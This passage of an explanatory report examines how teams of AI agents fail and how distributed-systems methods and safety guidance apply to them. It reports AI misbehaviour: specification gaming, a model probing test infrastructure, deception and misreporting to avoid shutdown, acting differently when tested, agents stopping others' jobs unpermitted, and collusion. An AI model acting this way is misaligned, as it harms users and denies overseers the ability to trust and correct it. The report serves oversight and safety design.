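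Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a separate project with the same initials, is the policy layer of a larger set of tools for governing agents. It has eight points at which software can check an agent's actions. The design also includes checks of information labels and tool permissions, and rules for what happens if a check itself fails.

For teams of agents, the most important parts of the OWASP standard are optional. The standard recommends hooks for starting a sub-agent or saving to memory where the platform can observe those events, but its mandatory core requires neither these hooks nor records of where data came from. In the delivery example, a Guardian with only the core would receive the mail agent's request to send the contract, but might have no way to tell that the address came from a web page. An optional provenance profile adds the source of each piece of data and what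 it was derived from, which label-based defences need. A Guardian may refuse to work with a platform that lacks this profile, and probably should if the agents can send confidential files.

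## Which distributed-systems methods work for teams of agents?

The methods that carry over best limit how long an agent waits, how often it repeats an action and how far a mistake spreads. They work if ordinary software applies them, rather than the model itself. Voting among agents helps less than it does in the textbook calculation, because agents tend to make the same mistakes. In recent experiments, teams often did better when one agent was responsible for the overall result, though some failures needed a different remedy.

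### Crashes and Byzantine faults

A distributed system is a group of computers that work on a shared job and communicate by sending messages. Engineers have spent decades learning to keep such systems running when some computers fail. In a crash fault, a computer stops and sends nothing more. In a Byzantine fault, it behaves arbitrarily, for example by sending false messages or sending conflicting messages to different computers.

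A team of agents can have both kinds of fault, crashes and wrong answers. If an agent's server fails, the usual methods detect the crash. If an agent invents a delivery date, the answer still arrives on time and in the right format. Engineers designed most everyday fault handling for crashes, so it would not stop the false date from reaching the next agent.

### Timeouts and retries

A timeout is a limit on how long a program waits for an answer before it treats the other side as failed. When the timeout expires, the program can't tell whether the other side has stopped or is only slow. A payment service, for example, might have taken the money even though its reply was lost. Good limits are harder to choose for agents, because the same request may take ten seconds or ten minutes depending on how many tools the agent calls. An agent stuck in a loop also looks busy, so the harness needs a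 limit on total time and spending. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rate limits that can interrupt long-running tasks.

After a timeout, the program usually tries again. This is safe if the operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Changing a delivery address is idempotent, but paying a bill is not, so payment services use a unique key for each request. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the earlier result without charging again.

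The key works only if the second request is the same as the first, but a retried agent may choose a different action. Suppose the purchasing agent orders 40 lamps from one vendor and the reply gets lost. The harness restarts the agent, which picks another vendor and creates a new key, so the company receives 80 lamps. To prevent this, the harness should create the key from the job and the step, so that the payment service refuses a second purchase for the same job from any vendor. It should also save the agent's decision before carrying it out, so a retry can resend the saved request without running the model again.

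Running the model again makes more sense when nothing has yet happened outside the system. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested groups of personal assistants that arranged shared meals and trips. They reran cases in which the group had ignored one user's request, changing nothing. The group honoured the request in 45.5% of reruns with Claude Opus 5 and 30.3% with Claude Sonnet 5. A company could use retries like this only if it could recognise the failures, and it often can't when an answer is false but well-formed.

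Retries can also multiply. If a planner calls a sub-agent, the sub-agent calls a tool and the tool queries a database, with up to three tries at each step, a broken database may receive 27 requests. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 agent failures from real deployments, including runaway loops and unlimited retries. Engineers normally lengthen the wait after each failure. For a team of agents, the harness should also keep one retry budget for the whole job.

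### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is software that sits between a program and a service the program depends on. After a set number of calls fail, it rejects new ones immediately, which gives the service time to recover. After a pause, it lets one call through and resumes normal operation if that call succeeds.

Circuit breakers work well for an agent's tools, but between agents it is harder to decide what counts as a failure. A breaker that counts errors and timeouts will never stop an agent that promptly returns invented delivery dates. It could instead count actions that a person refused, or outputs that fail a fixed check, such as a total that doesn't match the quantity and price. The Five Eyes agencies recommend a similar rule that automatically restricts an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly.

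The system also needs somewhere to send the work once the breaker has stopped an agent. In another test by Paliskara and colleagues, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, and the harness retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row. With GPT-5.6 Terra and no messages between agents, the harness retired at least one agent in 118 of 120 runs. In the harder half of the runs, where each patient's details arrived over several calls, 75 calls to retired agents went unanswered. They included calls from at least 63 of 1,045 urgent patients, and none of the 63 got an appointment in time. The rule correctly identified agents that had stopped responding, but nobody had arranged for another agent or a person to take their calls.

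### Sagas and checkpoints

A database can often cancel a half-finished transaction without leaving a trace. Work that spans several companies' systems has no shared "cancel" command, so engineers use a saga, in which each step has a compensating transaction that reverses its effects as far as possible. If the fourth step fails, the software compensates for the third, second and first. For the lamp order, this might look as follows:

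| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve €2,000 of the budget | Release the money | Another order that the company refused in the meantime |
| Pay the vendor | Request a refund | Fees, or a vendor that refuses |
| Email delivery instructions | Send a correction | A vendor that has already acted on the first email |
| Book a warehouse slot | Cancel the booking | Staff who have planned around it |

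The programmer of an ordinary saga knows its steps in advance, but an agent may choose its steps as it goes. A company therefore has to define a compensating action for each tool, and the harness has to record every call with the details needed to reverse it. Letting the model improvise a reversal is riskier, because it would be acting just after something had gone wrong, perhaps with the same false information in its input. A sent email can't be fully undone, so emails should come as late in the job as possible or wait for approval.

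A checkpoint is a saved copy of a program's state from which it can resume. An agent's checkpoint needs the conversation, its notes, its tool results and a list of unanswered requests. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo what the agent has done in the outside world, so an agent that paid a vendor after the checkpoint may pay again unless the harness checks its log first. Restoring also brings back any attacker's text that was in the agent's memory when the checkpoint was saved. The Five Eyes agencies recommend keeping versions an operator can return to when an agent behaves unpredictably. It seems wise to keep several, since the latest may already be corrupted.

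### What Byzantine agreement guarantees

Retries and sagas mostly deal with components that stop. Other components may keep running but send false messages, which is called Byzantine behavior. Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in 1980 that, without signed messages, a group of n members can be sure of reaching agreement despite f Byzantine members only if n ≥ 3f + 1. A group therefore needs at least four members to tolerate one Byzantine member and at least seven to tolerate two. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) restates this limit for agents. The result assumes that every member can message every other member directly and that messages arrive reliably within a known time.

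Without signed messages, a team of three agents can't tolerate even one faulty member. Suppose agent A tells B to pay a bill and tells C to hold it. B truthfully tells C that A said to pay. C would have received the same messages if A had told both of them to hold and B had lied about it, so C can't tell which of them is faulty. With a fourth member, the honest members can compare three versions of the instruction and take the majority. If A had signed its messages, C could have checked B's report directly, and a smaller group would be enough.

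"Faulty" here means that a member departs from the agreed procedure in any way. "Agree" means that all the non-faulty members settle on the same value, and that if they all started with the same value, they keep it. Neither definition requires the value to be true, so four agents that follow the procedure can agree on a false bank account number if they all read it in the same forged invoice. If one hidden instruction takes over all four, f is 4 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

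Agents told to reach agreement don't necessarily follow a procedure that achieves it. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on one of the numbers they had started with. No agent was malicious or had any reason to prefer one number, yet only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Groups of 16 succeeded less often than groups of four, and most failed runs ran out of time. The agents ran on two small Qwen3 models. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%, so leading models would probably do better still. Warning the larger model that some agents might be malicious, when none were, reduced its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

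Anand and Pappas found a simple remedy, also with a small model. Before each round, ordinary code removed the highest and lowest proposals, one from each end for every malicious agent, and showed the honest agents the rest. With two malicious agents, agreement rose from one of ten trials to all ten. The filter also worked when the researchers overestimated the number of malicious agents, which matters because an operator rarely knows that number.

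This suggests that fixed code should run the agreement procedure and that models should supply only the proposals. However, a malicious agent could evade the filter by proposing a plausible number, and the filter doesn't work on votes to approve or reject, which have no extremes to remove. Some other methods give more weight to confident agents. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) points out that one of these relies on each agent's own report of its confidence, which a malicious agent can exaggerate.

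### Three agents approving a payment

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a human also approve high-stakes ones. A moderate-stakes action may therefore go ahead without review by anyone outside the group of agents.

Suppose three reviewing agents each miss 5% of bad payments and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the majority misses 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.73%. Now suppose 4% of bad payments fool all three reviewers, perhaps with a convincing forged invoice. Each reviewer must then miss about 1.04% of the rest to still miss 5% overall. If those remaining errors are independent, the majority misses 4% + 96% × 0.03%, or about 4.0%. Out of 1,000 bad payments, one reviewer would let through 50, three independent reviewers about 7, and three reviewers with this shared weakness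 about 40.

Engineers call this common-mode failure, in which several components fail together from one cause. Adding reviewers doesn't help, since even 99 of them would all miss the same 4%. Letting any one reviewer block a payment doesn't help with those cases either, and it would stop more good payments. If each of the three reviewers independently blocked 5% of good payments by mistake, together they would block about 14%.

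### How similar are different models' mistakes?

Reviewers that run on different models make less similar mistakes than copies of one model, but their mistakes are still far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

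*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* reports a very similar correlation for forecasts by different models, 0.40, compared with 0.68 for copies of one model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Its measure probably exaggerates the problem, because it includes errors caused by surprising events, which make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

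Models' errors may also become more similar as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

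The measured correlations can be put into the payment example, with the same simple assumption that some cases fool all three reviewers and that their other errors are independent:

| Reviewers, each missing 5% | Correlation of errors | Majority misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 0.73% |
| Three different models | 0.39 | 2.3% |
| Three copies of one model | 0.68 | 3.5% |
| All fooled together in 4% of cases | 0.79 | 4.0% |

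These are rough estimates. Kohli's judges were wrong about a third of the time, on sentences that people also disagreed about. The correlation could differ for reviewers that rarely err.

Research on N-version programming supports a similar conclusion. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the versions decides each answer. A 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson found that programs written by different people often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which all the agents had read. Voting still reduced the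 average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* that groups of five programs achieved 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. The share was less than 30% when one model wrote all five programs.

The Five Eyes advice is therefore reasonable for moderate-stakes actions if a company expects only a modest improvement. Calculating the risk as if the reviewers were independent would understate it. A company can measure how often its reviewers all miss the same payment by testing them on 1,000 payments known to be bad. Independent reviewers with a 5% miss rate would almost never all miss the same one, while the reviewers in the 4% example would all miss about 40.

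Giving the reviewers different evidence should also help. One could compare the invoice with the delivery record while another checks the bank account against the vendor file, and a fixed rule could limit the payment amount. Each reviewer should vote before it receives the others' opinions. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team in which agents criticised one another's answers until the correct minority view disappeared.

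### How teams fail without an attacker

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known classification of team failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They collected more than 1,600 records of agent teams from seven software frameworks and identified 14 types of failure. Problems of system design, such as agents disobeying the task description or repeating finished steps, made up 44.2% of failures. Problems between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input, made up 32.3%, and poor checking of results made up 23.5%. These are shares of the failures found, so they don't show how often teams fail. The agents also ran on models that are now old.

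None of these failures requires an attacker or a broken computer, and a timeout or circuit breaker would catch few of them. The MAST list fits some teams better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Some MAST failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, can't happen to these agents, but they have other problems, such as never discovering that another agent has the ability they need.

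In a cascading failure, one component's failure causes others to fail, as when agents in the Five Eyes example accepted invented results. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a milder case, in which agents worked in sequence on a forecast and the later ones turned weak evidence into a confident probability without checking it. Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026) told NIST in *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information* that one compromised agent could corrupt the decisions of others within hours, and that detecting such cascades in large systems would require new research. Some older methods still help. Engineers divide systems into isolated sections so that a failure in one can't use up the resources of the rest, and a team of agents can have separate budgets and memories for the same reason. At each handoff, the harness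 can also check facts against their original source, such as the vendor file, instead of the previous agent's summary.

### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Dividing work among agents can make the result less safe, even if the agents share a goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

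The researchers set safety and savings goals that could not both be met, so the agents had to choose between them. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost $108,000, an average of $1,080 across all 100 patients, before any other costs. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

Teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents, the most capable of the five models, caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6 and no more than about 5 for the other two. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from how the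 team did on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. The programmers usually kept to their own parts of the code. Teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. After the researchers adjusted for these behaviours, the single agent's estimated advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the recommender task.

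| Change to the sepsis team | Estimated gain in cases caught | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 points | 6% |
| One programmer made safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Specification and safety lead | 31.8 points | 62% |

Combining a safety lead with a written specification was the most reliable measure in both tasks, although it only partly closed the recommender gap for Opus 4.6. Reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. This is another reason to be cautious about multi-agent approval, because a reviewer may also assume that someone else is responsible.

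The safety lead could change any file, which conflicts with least privilege. An attacker who fooled the lead could do more damage than one who fooled an ordinary programmer. A lead that could read every file and block the release, but not edit anything, would reduce this risk, though it might fix fewer problems. The study used only Claude models, so the results may differ for other models.

### When each agent has its own user

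Paliskara and colleagues studied a harder case, in which each agent works for a different person and all of them need the same limited resource. They compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone, using 77 scenarios and up to five models. The teams in the table could exchange messages, and the figures are for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best possible result:

| Shared resource | Coordinator | Team | Team with added measures |
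|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, under a lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 97%, with a known order of priority and a lead that dropped the last item |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84% | 71% | 95%, with explicit instructions on booking urgent patients |

As computing-budget teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

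The clinic instructions required agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call. The 95% result shows that much of the problem was unclear procedure, but not that a team is better than a coordinator, since only the team received the instructions. Opus 5 agents often had all the facts about an urgent patient and still offered a later day because they were reluctant to move someone else's routine appointment.

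A lead agent did not help with the group meals and trips. In at least 94% of cases, one user's request had been sent to the agent that placed the order, but the request was in the model's input when the agent ordered in only 47% to 67%. The rest of the time, the agent ordered with unread messages. When the researchers reran failed cases and let only a lead place the order, the results were about the same as for an unchanged rerun. When the platform instead blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, the success rate rose to 73% for Opus 5 and 62% for Sonnet 5. Databases have long used a similar safeguard that rejects updates based on out-of-date information. This kind of check adds little overhead, doesn't depend on the model's judgement and would suit any tool that agents share.

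Sometimes agents fail to coordinate because they all reason in the same way. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that saw the same record and had to spread their requests so that the group could finish eight jobs. Groups using the model Sol finished 6.0 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when the researchers gave each agent a different number, and fell to 5.1 when all nine got the same number. Gemini also did best with different numbers, while a third model, Haiku, made the same choice every time. Network engineers similarly use random delays so that two computers whose messages collide don't resend at the same moment. A platform could hand out numbers without putting any agent in charge, which might be useful when the agents belong to different companies and no one can appoint a lead.

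## What does AI safety guidance add, and does it fit teams of agents?

AI safety guidance deals with harm that an agent causes when nobody is attacking it, which most security catalogues leave out. It also covers how to test a model, how much freedom to give an agent and when to involve a person. Most of this guidance concerns a single model or agent. Singapore's framework discusses teams of agents, but it describes their risks in more detail than the tests that would reveal them.

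### Harm without an attacker

Suppose a user asks an email agent to delete everything from last month and everything from a certain sender. Anthropic gave NIST a similar example, in which the agent deletes both groups of emails when the user meant only the emails in both. If there were 600 emails from last month, 200 from the sender and 15 in both groups, the agent would delete 785 emails instead of 15, and it would have permission to delete all of them.

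In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent with no access to the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information. The agent is allowed to read each document, so a review of its permissions would find nothing wrong.

Anthropic argues that NIST's documents miss such cases because they assume that an outsider attacks the system or that a person deliberately misuses it. For example, an attacker starts all seven sample incidents in NIST's guide to incident response. NIST has since begun to fill this gap, partly through the category of control incidents that it introduced with NSA and CISA in October. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice from November, also counts harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as incidents.

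In the Five Eyes guide, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners combine security and AI safety concerns. They list prompt injection under behaviour risks, alongside problems that AI safety researchers study, including misread intentions, specification gaming and deception.

Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, like the agent that turned off security updates to avoid restarts. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a case in a hacking test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the test's infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI treats its count of such cheating as a minimum because its monitor may miss some attempts.

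The agencies say deception includes giving false information, hiding abilities, misreporting actions to avoid a shutdown, and concealing a security flaw instead of reporting it.

These problems need different remedies. An agent that summarises a request before acting gives the user a chance to correct a misreading. A fixed rule against disabling updates blocks one shortcut, though the agent may find another. Neither measure helps much if the agent gives a false report of what it did. The operator then needs evidence from a source the agent can't write to, such as the bank's record of a payment.

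### How the main documents work

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is a voluntary method for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and it has four functions. For a procurement agent, "govern" would include naming the person responsible for it. "Map" would cover what the agent is for and whom it could harm, such as suppliers that it wrongly rejects. "Measure" would cover tests of how often that happens, though the framework sets no pass marks. "Manage" would cover what to do about it, including switching the agent off. The framework is broader than a control catalogue because it treats unfair and unreliable results as risks even if the system is secure.

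NIST added a generative AI profile to its framework in July 2024. According to Anthropic, the draft profile named misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour as risks, but the final version left them out. Neither the framework nor the profile has specific guidance on interacting agents.

AI developers' frontier safety frameworks start from what a model can do. A developer names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it and tests whether new models reach it. Those that do need stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model's files, filters against misuse or closer monitoring. Anthropic's thresholds include the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological or chemical weapons. It revised both shortly before publishing its *Risk Report* (2026) in August.

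That report also contains a long argument about misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that safeguards would probably limit catastrophic harm from the misalignment Anthropic already knows about. None is specifically about groups of interacting agents. The frameworks are also meant for very large harms, so a model below every threshold could still run an invoice agent that pays the wrong supplier.

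Companies that deploy agents need guidance closer to their own work. Singapore launched a framework for them in January 2026 and promised to keep revising it (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Version 1.5 followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) groups its advice under four aims: limit the risks in advance, keep people accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly.

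IMDA lists the risks of agent teams separately. Companies may lose track of how many agents they have. Agents may interpret the same request differently, work against each other or behave as if they were colluding. IMDA recommends that agents exchange structured messages instead of free text and share less memory.

| Guidance | Version | Main audience | Does it address interacting agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
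| AI Risk Management Framework | 1.0, January 2023; generative AI profile, July 2024 | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Not specifically |
| Anthropic's frontier framework | As applied in the August 2026 risk report | The developer itself | The misalignment argument is about models |
| Singapore's framework | 1.5, May 2026; updated 5 June | Organisations that deploy agents | Yes, with separate risks and advice on testing |
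| Five Eyes guide | May 2026 | Developers, vendors and operators | Yes, mainly under structural risks |

### Does a test of one model predict what a team will do?

AI safety guidance often doesn't fit teams of agents. In experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, the gap between teams and single agents varied widely with the model and the task.

Agents can also conflict even when each passes its own tests. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Testers might judge the support agent by complaints settled and the revenue agent by money saved. Both agents could then score well while customers never received the refunds they were promised.

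Collusion is harder to test for. IMDA describes pricing agents at different companies that observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being instructed to cooperate. A company could reproduce this in its own tests only if it had a good imitation of the other companies' agents.

The number of situations to test grows quickly with the size of the team. If each of six agents can take any of five actions at one step, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations for that step alone.

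The proposed fix is to test the whole system as well as its parts. IMDA recommends realistic conditions, many repeated runs, and tests of how one compromised agent affects the others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest varying the agents' autonomy and whether other agents are present. They also mention chaos testing, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system. For a team of procurement agents, testers could shut down one agent and make another return false vendor details. They could then count the wrong payments, which matter more than whether each agent's messages looked sensible.

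Testers should also check the steps an agent takes. In trials by Google and Singapore government agencies, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application did not need. A test that checked only whether the agent completed the form could have missed this.

System tests take a lot of resources to repeat. If each of six agents changes every two months, the team changes about 36 times a year. IMDA suggests a light review for minor changes, such as small edits to a prompt, and a full one for a new model. But it also warns that small changes can have large effects in a complex system. It would be safer to base the amount of retesting on which other agents rely on the one that changed. For example, rewording a vendor report may look minor, but it matters if the payment agent reads that report.

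### Does behaviour in a test predict behaviour in use?

The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluation to get good results. Since the agencies published their guide, evidence has grown that models often consider whether they are being tested.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

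A model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and it can reach that conclusion without acting differently. A result from Anthropic comes closer to measuring an effect on behavior. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge model scored each transcript from an automated audit. The judge connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in those choices.

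An invented and extreme case shows why the size matters. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 5% of the runs it treats as real and never in runs it treats as tests. If it treats 96% of test runs as tests, testers will see the action in only 0.2% of runs (4% × 5%). If it treats 10% of real jobs as tests, it will take the action in 4.5% of real jobs (90% × 5%), a rate more than 20 times as high. The AISI finding does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but a low failure rate in testing can't rule it out.

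Even specialists with similar results can disagree about the cause. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models could tell they were being tested.

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake of excusing bad behaviour because the model thought its situation was simulated. After an incident in AISI's own tests, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was targeting were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A company choosing a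 model should therefore give a bad test result more weight than a good one.

A team could make the problem worse, because an agent that suspects a test might mention it in a message and influence the others. Testers could search the agents' messages for such remarks and compare the team's behaviour with and without them.

### Can a person approve the risky steps?

A person reviewing agents' requests can catch some dangerous steps if there are few requests and each contains the relevant facts. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well for a while. There are still few published measurements of how people review agents' requests, so it's hard to say how quickly reviewers' attention fades.

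IMDA suggests organisations measure this themselves. One indicator is the override rate, the share of an agent's actions that people reject or change. A low rate may mean reviewers approve everything automatically. Very short response times may also indicate automation bias or fatigue.

The override rate is hard to interpret when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a reviewer handles 500 a week. A perfect reviewer would reject one request every two weeks on average, and would have nothing to reject in about 61% of weeks (0.999⁵⁰⁰). In those weeks, their override rate would be zero, the same as that of someone who approved everything.

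A better check would be to plant harmless test requests that a careful person should reject. With 20 of these, a reviewer who catches 90% would reject about 18, and one who approves everything would reject none. The system would have to block the planted actions even if the reviewer approved them.

Reviewers' time is also limited, and 500 requests at two minutes each would take almost 17 hours. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, since reviewers may struggle with long logs. In a team of agents, however, a short request may leave out the information that reveals the risk. When the mail agent asked to send a contract to a haulage company, the address looked ordinary, and only the research agent's records would have shown that it came from a web page. The harness should therefore add the origin of the address to the request.

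Anthropic wants models to do some of this work by asking when they are unsure. It reports that Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest ones. The figures don't show whether Claude asks before the most dangerous actions, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always stop at the right moments.

Anthropic also recommends showing users a plan before the agent starts, so they can judge the whole approach instead of each step separately. The plan has to be short enough to read. In a team, it should list what each agent will do, because a plan from the coordinator may not cover decisions that the other agents make later.

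### Graded autonomy and least agency

Giving agents less freedom also reduces the number of approvals. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. Least privilege limits the action-space. OWASP's list for agentic applications adds "least agency", the principle that an agent should have no more autonomy than its task needs. For example, a company that pays the same rent every month could use a fixed script instead of an agent.

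Graded autonomy applies this idea in steps. According to IMDA, the software company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake could do, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act after the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
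| 30% | Failed connections, changes to accounting categories | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, new software releases | Nothing |

This arrangement reserves engineers' attention for the requests that need it most. But Dayos treats every action in the first group as reversible, which seems optimistic. If an agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can change it again after an audit days later, but it can't take back the files the impostor has already copied.

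Other organisations expand autonomy over time, as the Five Eyes agencies advise. Singapore's GovTech agency first gave coding agents only to its own employees, without MCP connections and only for lower-risk systems. The OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, has taken up similar ideas in a framework for its examiners, with risk tiers for agents. The framework covers "human-in-the-loop" controls, where a person usually approves an action in advance, and "human-on-the-loop" controls, where a person watches and can step in.

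IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions, such as payments, permanent deletions and messages to other people, and for high-stakes or unusual ones. Anthropic notes that an MCP tool's description can mark an action as destructive. This hint is useful but depends on the tool's owner, so the company running the agent should also keep its own list of destructive actions.

Teams complicate both measures. One agent might change a delivery date, which is easy to undo, and another might react by emailing 300 customers, which isn't. A company that graded the agents separately could give the first one too much freedom. It would be better to grade each job by the most serious outcome its agents could cause together.

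### Is the guidance too vague to implement?

Some of the guidance is vague. The Five Eyes agencies tell developers to ensure that a system "correctly interprets intent before execution", but give no method for checking this. IMDA warns about low override rates without suggesting how low is too low. A company could formally follow such advice and change very little. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a non-profit supported by AI developers, told NIST that significant gaps remain in guidance on how agents should get access to tools and how multi-agent systems should interact securely.

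Frontier frameworks have precise-sounding thresholds, but each developer sets and revises its own. Outside review can help only as far as the developer permits it. METR, an independent evaluator, had a limited view of Anthropic's August risk assessment. Its reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

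The main argument against detailed rules is that it is too early for them. Anthropic argues that companies are still trying many designs for teams of agents, and that fixed security patterns could lock in poor ones. Anthropic sells agents, so it would benefit from flexible rules, but the speed of change supports its argument. IMDA, for example, had to substantially revise its own framework within four months.

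IMDA also illustrates its general advice with examples from companies. Tencent's coding agent can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, which lasts for one session. The agent can save approval for a command, but it asks again if a later version of the command looks suspicious. Other engineering teams could copy these rules, but the companies supplied the examples and had reason to choose ones that worked.

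The reply is convincing for the design of agents but less so for measurement. A standard could require a company to report how often its team of agents as a whole takes forbidden actions in a set number of test runs, and what share of planted bad requests its reviewers catch. It would not need to dictate how the agents communicate. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum asked NIST for better evaluation methods, and MDDI announced in January that guidelines for testing agentic applications were in preparation.

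## What should happen when an agent acts outside its instructions?

The operator should stop the agent, save the evidence, reverse the agent's actions where possible and tell anyone affected. Standard incident response already includes these steps, but it mostly treats incidents as attacks on a system. In October 2026, US agencies published guidance for incidents caused by an agent. The guidance is voluntary, and companies that only use agents are not its main audience.

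### How standard incident response works

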